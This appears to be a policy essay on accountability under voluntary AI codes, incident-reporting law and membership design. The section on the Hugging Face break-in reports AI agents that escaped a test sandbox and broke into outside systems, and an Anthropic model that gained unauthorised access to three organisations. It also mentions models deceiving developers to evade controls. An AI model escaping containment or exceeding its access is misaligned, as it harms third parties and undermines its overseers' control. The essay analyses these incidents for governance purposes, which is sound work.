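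The measures could prevent gaps and overlaps in responsibility within a company, since the AI Office can ask who was responsible for a given risk and expect one answer. They do not cover a deployer that cannot sign the code, or specify how a provider and its customers should divide responsibilities.

### When developers use their own models

A developer that uses its own model cannot pass the blame to a customer or a supplier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write code or run experiments, for example, is both developer and deployer in the ordinary sense of the words. But there are no customers to notice a fault and complain, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

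Whether a law covers internal deployment often depends on how it defines "deploy". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. A court might not accept all of these interpretations.

US state lawmakers have differed on whether a developer that uses its own AI system is deploying it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, defined a deployer as someone doing business in the state who deploys a high-risk system, and defined "deploy" as "use". A bank that built its own credit-scoring system and used it there would have been a deployer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, except for training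 and evaluating models. California's SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to others. It separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The EU's AI Act may also apply to a model that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even internally. The paper describes the exemption for systems made solely for scientific research as narrow. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies against assuming that the Act doesn't cover a model kept in-house.

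Voluntary codes rarely mention laboratories' internal use of their models. Even if a laboratory reports under the Hiroshima framework as both developer and deployer, its single set of answers may not show whether its staff use a model under the same safeguards as customers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

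OpenAI had made the models and was running the test, so this is not a case of many hands in the usual sense. It does show how little outsiders, and sometimes the company itself, can see of internal use. OpenAI has said that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). It is harder to say whether any rules required OpenAI to report what had happened.

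Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, but this does not prove that the company accepted a duty to report. It conceded little by reporting, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

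The reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, which is one reason the next incident might be different. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its involvement gave the AI Office a fairly clear basis for expecting a report, but that basis would be much less clear if the unreleased model had acted alone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

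Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that even this incident was probably outside the rules, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, but the conditions were real for Hugging Face, and exempting an attack on another company is hard to reconcile with the purpose of exempting laboratory work.

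The Commission reads the Act broadly and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for the most advanced models run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Only a court can settle what the AI Office can do about a model before its release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on this, since the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

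The other reason concerns harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is a list of outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that escapes but does no damage may therefore create no duty to report, although regulators would probably want to know about it. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, where they stole nothing and caused no demonstrated harm. OpenAI reported that incident, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it had not reported a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to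 require a report.

American state laws are narrower still. Arnold and Llerena examined those of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The other requires a model to deceive its developer to get round controls, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all these conditions, especially the last. They also object that a company may need to investigate before it knows whether a model deceived anyone, when the point of a report is to start that investigation. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, indicated dangerous capabilities or revealed a security failure.

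Strict rules could plausibly make companies more secretive. In the UVA Darden business school article *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter argues that regulation should aim for rapid disclosure and avoid discouraging voluntary reports. This is a good reason to treat honest reporters leniently, but not to leave reporting voluntary, because, as Arnold and Llerena note, companies that volunteer information then face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

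The AI Office has since used its powers to request information. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office then sent both companies formal requests. According to Uuk, the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. Readers who find a voluntary report insufficient have no comparable power to request information.

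### What the Hiroshima code would have required

The Hiroshima code applies to the break-in more easily than the AI Act does. OpenAI develops advanced AI on any reading of the code, and the actions cover work before release, so the code applies whether or not a model was on the market. Under action 1, organisations should test for offensive hacking ability and do so in secure environments. OpenAI was running the sort of test that the code recommends, but the environment turned out not to be secure.

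The code is less demanding about what should happen next. Action 2 covers incidents, but only after deployment, so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply to the unreleased model. Action 4 encourages developers to share information about safety risks and dangerous capabilities with governments and others "as appropriate". OpenAI arguably did this with its public announcement. The code sets no deadline for sharing and does not specify how much detail is enough.

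| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Organisation developing the most advanced AI |
| Covers an unreleased model under test | Disputed | Yes, if the incident fits the narrow definition | Yes |
| Who can judge | AI Office | State authorities | No named body |
| What can follow a breach | Fines and limits on market access | Civil penalties | Nothing under the code |

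A critic could fairly say that OpenAI fell short of action 1, and OpenAI could reply that no test environment is perfectly secure. The code gives nobody the job of deciding between them, so it has the weakest accountability of the three despite having the broadest coverage.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire consequences

Under consumer protection law, an organisation can face legal action for breaking a promise it advertised. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from the EU. A company that told customers it followed an AI code while ignoring it could face a similar case. The FTC's authority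 generally does not cover non-profits, so it would not reach most charities and many universities that sign a code.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that falsely claims to have signed a code of conduct is always acting unfairly. Breaking a commitment in a code can also count as misleading if the trader has indicated that it is bound by the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy.

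These conditions exclude much of what AI codes contain. The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by a set date is easy to verify, but the promise in the Hiroshima code to share information "as appropriate" is not. A vague definition of scope also makes a promise hard to verify, because a company can deny that it covered the model in question. The directive also protects only consumers, so it would not help the city that bought the benefits tool or the applicant, who bought nothing.

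Procurement terms could help the city more. A public buyer can copy a code's commitments into its contract and make them precise. The city could require the software firm to test the tool for bias on local applications, report faults within a fixed number of days and accept an outside audit. If the firm failed to comply, the city could withhold payment or end the contract. A contract can fill a gap in a code by specifying who has to act. But it binds only those who sign it, so the firm would need matching promises from the laboratory, which might refuse to negotiate with a small customer. The applicant would usually have no right to enforce these terms.

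A wider group can bring complaints under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines are recommendations on responsible business from about 50 governments, each of which must run an office called a National Contact Point. A trade union, a campaign group or an affected person can complain to this office. The office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination, offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. It cannot fine a company or force it to take part. The main pressure is public criticism, though Canada, for example, can withdraw government support for a company's business abroad if the company refuses to cooperate.

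A company does not have to sign anything for someone to complain about it under the Guidelines. The Guidelines do not precisely define "multinational enterprise". The main test is whether an organisation operates internationally and has a commercial form, purpose or activities. In 2016 the Swiss contact point accepted a complaint against the conservation charity WWF, so a university or non-profit that sells AI services abroad may not be exempt.

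### Firms that never signed a code

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains how companies should apply the Guidelines to AI. Due diligence means looking for harm a company may be involved in, preventing or reducing it, and reporting the results. The guidance is recent, and consultancies are still explaining to companies whether it covers them, as G&Institute did in *New Issue Brief Breaks Down OECD’s Guidelines* in August 2026.

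It divides enterprises into three broad groups: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power or money; those that design, build, deploy or operate AI systems; and those that use AI in their own operations, products or services. In the housing-benefit example, a company that rents computing power to the laboratory would be a supplier, and the laboratory and the software firm would be among those that build AI. A private landlord that used the same tool to screen tenants would be a user. Few of the voluntary codes include commitments for investors or data suppliers.

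Under the OECD's general approach to due diligence, a company's responsibilities depend on how it is connected to the harm. A company that causes harm should stop and help to put it right. If it contributes to harm that others also cause, it should end its own part, help with the remedy and press the others to change. If its only connection is through a business partner, it should still use what influence it has. So even if the software firm showed that bias testing was the city's job, it would still be expected to act if it had contributed to the harm. This approach closes many of the gaps that role-based definitions leave, though several companies may still wait for one another to act.

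The guidance covers companies that have not signed any code because it is based on the Guidelines, which governments address to all multinational enterprises operating in or from their countries. Neither Meta nor xAI has reported under the Hiroshima framework, but a campaign group could still file a complaint about either company's AI with a contact point. The contact point could then publish its view of the company's conduct, even if the company declined to take part.

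## Does a code work better with wide or narrow membership?

A body that runs a voluntary AI code can restrict it to the few companies that train the most powerful models, or open it to almost any organisation that builds or uses AI. AI codes are too new for researchers to have compared the two approaches directly. The best evidence comes from older voluntary programmes on pollution and human rights, where checks on members seem to have mattered more than the number of members.

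### The case for wide membership

Many harms from AI depend on decisions that developers don't make. In the housing-benefit example, the laboratory has no access to the city's records and does not know which applicants will find it hardest to appeal. A code that includes the city can call for it to test the tool on local cases and give applicants a way to challenge a result. A code for laboratories alone can do little more than call for better instructions from the laboratory.

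Wide membership can also help organisations that would keep a promise if they knew how. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, notes that some members may break their promises because they lack the skills or information to keep them. This may be especially true of small firms that join because their customers expect it. Such a firm could learn from Microsoft's report how to test a chatbot. A code limited to large laboratories would instead spread good practice among the companies that need it least.

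The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, has argued for wide membership for longer than the backers of any AI code. Its members commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its director, Georg Kell, said in a 2010 interview that the Compact kept its entry barrier "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve (quoted in Berliner and Prakash, 2014, *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*).

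A large membership can also make a label better known. Potoski and Prakash compare this to a language, which is more useful to learn the more people speak it. For example, a city that sees the same label in every tender has a reason to find out what it means.

### The case for narrow membership

A code for a few similar organisations can contain precise promises. For example, a handful of laboratories could agree to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before they release it. If a school and a fashion retailer must also be able to sign the code, drafters will be tempted to replace that promise with one to manage risks appropriately, which is too vague for anyone to clearly break.

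Readers can also compare reports from similar members more easily, which Bogen and colleagues found difficult to do with the first Hiroshima reports. Membership is more informative when some organisations don't have it. If every supplier in a tender belongs to the code, membership doesn't help the buyer choose between them.

The published positions of business, civil society and researchers do not divide neatly into support for wide or narrow membership. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), from the group that represents companies at the OECD, described the framework as aimed "specifically" at developers of the most advanced AI. It welcomed the common format because it could make companies' measures comparable. Narrow membership serves comparability well, but the statement did not oppose including deployers, and it came out a year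 before the OECD opened the framework to them.

Civil society critics have mostly complained about enforcement. Berliner and Prakash quote Daniel Mittler of Greenpeace, who said of the Global Compact in 2007 that the world needed "real actions that can be measured and monitored". CAIDP similarly urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into law. Neither asked for fewer members, and a law would normally cover more companies than a voluntary code.

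Some researchers favour wide membership with different commitments for different members. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend tailoring commitments to a particular company or to one layer of the supply chain. They point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models.

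### Codes as clubs

Potoski and Prakash analyse voluntary programmes using the economic theory of clubs, which dates from a 1965 article by James Buchanan. A golf club can keep outsiders off its course, and one member's game does not normally prevent another's. In a voluntary programme, the shared good is a reputation. The main cost to members is keeping their promises, and in return customers, investors and regulators think better of them.

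A programme needs standards for its members and ways to enforce them. Potoski and Prakash call the enforcement methods "swords" and list three: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Demanding standards give a programme a better reputation but put off companies for which the benefits don't justify the effort. If the standards look demanding but nobody checks compliance, a poor performer can join, do very little and still benefit from the reputation that other members have earned.

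Lenox (2004) discusses two versions of this problem in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. In adverse selection, poor performers are especially keen to join because they have the most to hide. In moral hazard, members reduce their effort after joining.

Potoski and Prakash warn that the body running a programme might quietly weaken the standards after the label has won people's trust. The OECD widened the Hiroshima framework openly, but a customer who learned in 2025 that the label was for developers of advanced AI could still misread the label in 2026.

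### A worked example

Suppose 100 firms supply AI tools to cities. Twenty are careful, which costs each €60,000 a year, and the other 80 are not. Cities cannot tell the two kinds apart, but would pay €100,000 a year more for a supplier they knew to be careful. All 20 careful firms belong to a code of conduct. Any other firm can join by filling in a form, which costs it €5,000, and nobody checks the answers.

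Cities know roughly what share of the members are careful and pay accordingly, so the label is worth €100,000 multiplied by that share.

| Low-effort members | Careful share of members | Value of the label | Net gain to a careful member | Net gain to a low-effort member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | €100,000 | €40,000 | None yet |
| 10 | 67% | €66,700 | €6,700 | €61,700 |
| 20 | 50% | €50,000 | −€10,000 | €45,000 |
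| 60 | 25% | €25,000 | −€35,000 | €20,000 |

Once 14 low-effort firms have joined, the label is no longer worth enough to cover the cost of being careful. Even before that, each careful firm could save €55,000 by cutting its effort and keeping the label. If all 80 low-effort firms join, every supplier has the label, so a city learns nothing from it.

Now suppose every applicant must pay €10,000 for an outside audit that passes all careful firms but fails nine in ten low-effort ones. A low-effort firm would spend €15,000 for a one-in-ten chance of a label worth at most €100,000, so it would lose at least €5,000 on average. A careful firm would still gain €30,000. The code would remain open to all 100 firms, but only the careful ones would have a reason to apply.

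The example assumes that every city recognises the label. Suppose instead that 60% of cities recognise it when the code has 20 careful members, and 95% do once ten low-effort firms have joined. The label's average value then rises from €60,000 to about €63,000, even though the label is less reliable. Sponsors of a little-known code may therefore be right to accept some low-effort members, at least for a while.

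Opening a code to deployers can also weaken the label by adding organisations that do different work, even if they make as much effort. If 20 careful deployers join 20 careful laboratories, all 40 members deserve the label, but a customer choosing a model learns less from it because half the members may never have tested one. Publishing each member's role would solve this, but it would not reveal which members make little effort.

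### What happened in environmental programmes

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Every company in the association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members assessed their own progress and were not required to have outsiders verify it.

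*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It took toxic emissions from a federal register, gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The programme's members included 130 of the firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

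Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left, so the steady decline in the worked example did not happen here, at least in the first six years.

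After Responsible Care introduced outside monitoring in 2005, its members began to pollute less than non-members, according to a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado that Berliner and Prakash summarise. This is the most useful comparison for AI codes because the programme improved after changing how it checked members, without limiting membership to the cleanest firms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes share features including impartial checks and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

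ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, shows that a very large programme can work. By 2010, 250,000 facilities in 155 countries and many industries had joined. Outside auditors check them. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski 2006) reports that members also pollute less on average. But Berliner and Prakash cite a British study in which certification did not improve facilities' regulatory performance, so an audit does not guarantee improvement.

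Strict entry rules can keep membership small. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) compares programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To join 33/50, a company only had to write a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one of 17 chemicals by any amount. About 1,300 facilities joined. Performance Track demanded more and offered fewer routine inspections in return, but had only about 550 facilities after eight years. Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA screened applicants harder when it offered larger rewards, because favouring a bad company would have been politically risky.

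The easy programme may still have done some good. According to the EPA, participants in 33/50 cut the targeted chemicals by 49% between 1991 and 1994, while non-participants cut them by 30%. But new regulations and changes in reporting could explain part of the fall, and the agency never checked whether individual companies had kept their promises.

### How the UN Global Compact treats different members

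The UN Global Compact accepts universities, cities and charities as well as companies, but asks companies and non-business members for different reports. Its *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026) sets out the rules for companies, and its *Policy on Communicating Engagement for Non-Business Organizations* (2025) covers the other members.

| | Companies | Non-business members |
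|---|---|---|
| How often they report | Every year | Every two years |
| What they submit | A statement by the chief executive, plus a questionnaire, a sustainability report or both | A statement by the head of the organisation, a description of practical actions and a measurement of results |
| Main subject | The company's own conduct | The organisation's support for the Compact and its principles |
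| If they miss the deadline | The Compact lists them as "non-communicating" | The same |
| When the Compact expels them | After five more months without a report (for 2026 reports, on 1 January 2027) | After six more months without a report |

This arrangement spares a small charity a long questionnaire about things like water use and emissions. But it divides members by type of organisation, which would work badly for AI. A university that trains and releases a model does much the same work as a commercial laboratory, yet under rules like these it would mainly describe how it supports the code. Under the OECD's division by role, the university would answer questions about its model.

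Expelling a member for bad conduct is much harder than expelling one for failing to communicate. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* acknowledges that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor members' performance. The Compact can expel a company for systematic or egregious abuse as a last resort, if the company has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. It can also remove a company whose continued listing would damage the Compact's reputation. If a company refuses to discuss an allegation, the Compact may mark it as "non-communicating" until it agrees to talk.

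The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* lists 20,587 former members, including many small firms and some universities. Another 4,727 members were on its list of *Non-Communicating Participants* after the July 2026 deadline. The lists don't include a reason for each case, but under the rules a missed report is by far the most likely one. A small firm that behaves well but forgets to report is therefore more likely to be delisted than a company that behaves badly but reports on time.

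Berliner and Prakash tested whether membership changed companies' behaviour. They followed 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which had joined by the end of 2009. They used ratings from an investment research firm, which recorded "strengths", such as having a human rights policy, separately from "concerns", such as substantial emissions. They compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years.

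Members' strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations relative to non-members, but their concerns also rose by about 0.7. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided expensive ones. The result is based on only 42 companies, and some of it weakens under a different statistical model. Analysts may also have looked harder at a company's failings because it had joined, although Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this.

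Membership may have had some effect on how companies respond to criticism. Thrall (2021) notes that public bodies can do little to monitor multinational companies with complicated structures. Even so, large multinationals that belong to the Compact are more likely than others to reply publicly to human rights allegations. This helps campaigners, but a reply does not mean the company has changed anything.

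The Compact is the most similar of these programmes to the Hiroshima reporting framework. Both accept many kinds of organisation, publish what members write about themselves and can remove those that stop reporting. The Compact's record suggests that the Hiroshima framework will work poorly unless someone starts to check the reports.

### Early and late signatories of the White House commitments

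Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The last column below is recalculated from their scores, leaving out protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content, the two commitments whose scores depend most obviously on what a company makes. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for marking content, while those with no important model to protect could score zero for security.

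| Signatories | Mean score | Range | Mean without the two commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (7 companies) | 69.0% | 36.7% to 83.3% | 67.7% |
| September 2023 (8 companies) | 44.6% | 36.7% to 53.3% | 39.7% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 13.3% | | 17.4% |

The gap between the first two groups grows slightly when those two commitments are excluded, so they don't explain it. A supporter of narrow membership could fairly point out that the average fell each time the White House added companies. Anyone who assumed all 16 companies were doing as much as OpenAI or Anthropic would have been wrong.

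But the scores do not show that adding companies made the commitments less effective. The eight companies that joined later may not have caused the first seven to do less, and they may have done more themselves than they would have outside. Wang and colleagues could not measure either effect because they did not score any company before it signed or any that never signed.

Six of the first seven companies to sign belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for makers of the most advanced AI, and those six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the second group's average. This suggests that a company's size and business mattered more than when it signed. Many of the later companies mainly sold chips, data services or business software, and had less reason to publish the safety documents that earned points.

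The promises also differed in scope. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House changed it for the September group from models more powerful than the industry frontier to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Palantir's promises could therefore apply to a model far behind OpenAI's. Time is a weaker explanation for the gap between the first two groups, because both had at least 15 months before the scoring ended. Apple had only about five.

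The scores also measure what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company that protects its weights well but does not disclose this would score zero. Large companies with staff to write public reports have an advantage, as they would under the Hiroshima framework.

### Can separate questions for each role keep reports comparable?

The OECD has tried to get the benefits of both wide and narrow membership by keeping one framework and recommending different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. A city can then compare deployers and ignore the answers about training data.

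The White House study offers some support for this. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or about 76%. One of the main causes of disagreement was uncertainty over how a commitment applied to a particular company. Questions written for a role should remove some of that uncertainty.

Separate forms for developers and deployers will not remove all the problems of wide membership. A bank that uses AI to assess loans and a school that uses it to plan lessons are both deployers, but their answers about risk would have little in common. Companies with several roles still give one set of answers. A careless deployer can fill in a deployer's form as easily as a general one, so the low-effort members in the worked example would remain.

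A first test could use the 16 organisations that reported in both 2025 and 2026. Independent readers could score both reports from each organisation on the same practices. If the role-based questions help, the readers should agree with one another more often about the 2026 reports, especially for organisations with a single role. However, the OECD introduced more tick-boxes at the same time, which could also increase agreement. To separate the two effects, the OECD could randomly give volunteers either a general form or a role-based one, with tick-boxes in both.

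Comparable answers can still be inaccurate. To find out whether the label is informative, researchers would need outside evidence, such as audits or incident records, on organisations that report and similar ones that don't, from before and after the first group joined. If deployers that report test their systems no better than deployers that don't report, a well-designed form has only made their claims easier to compare.
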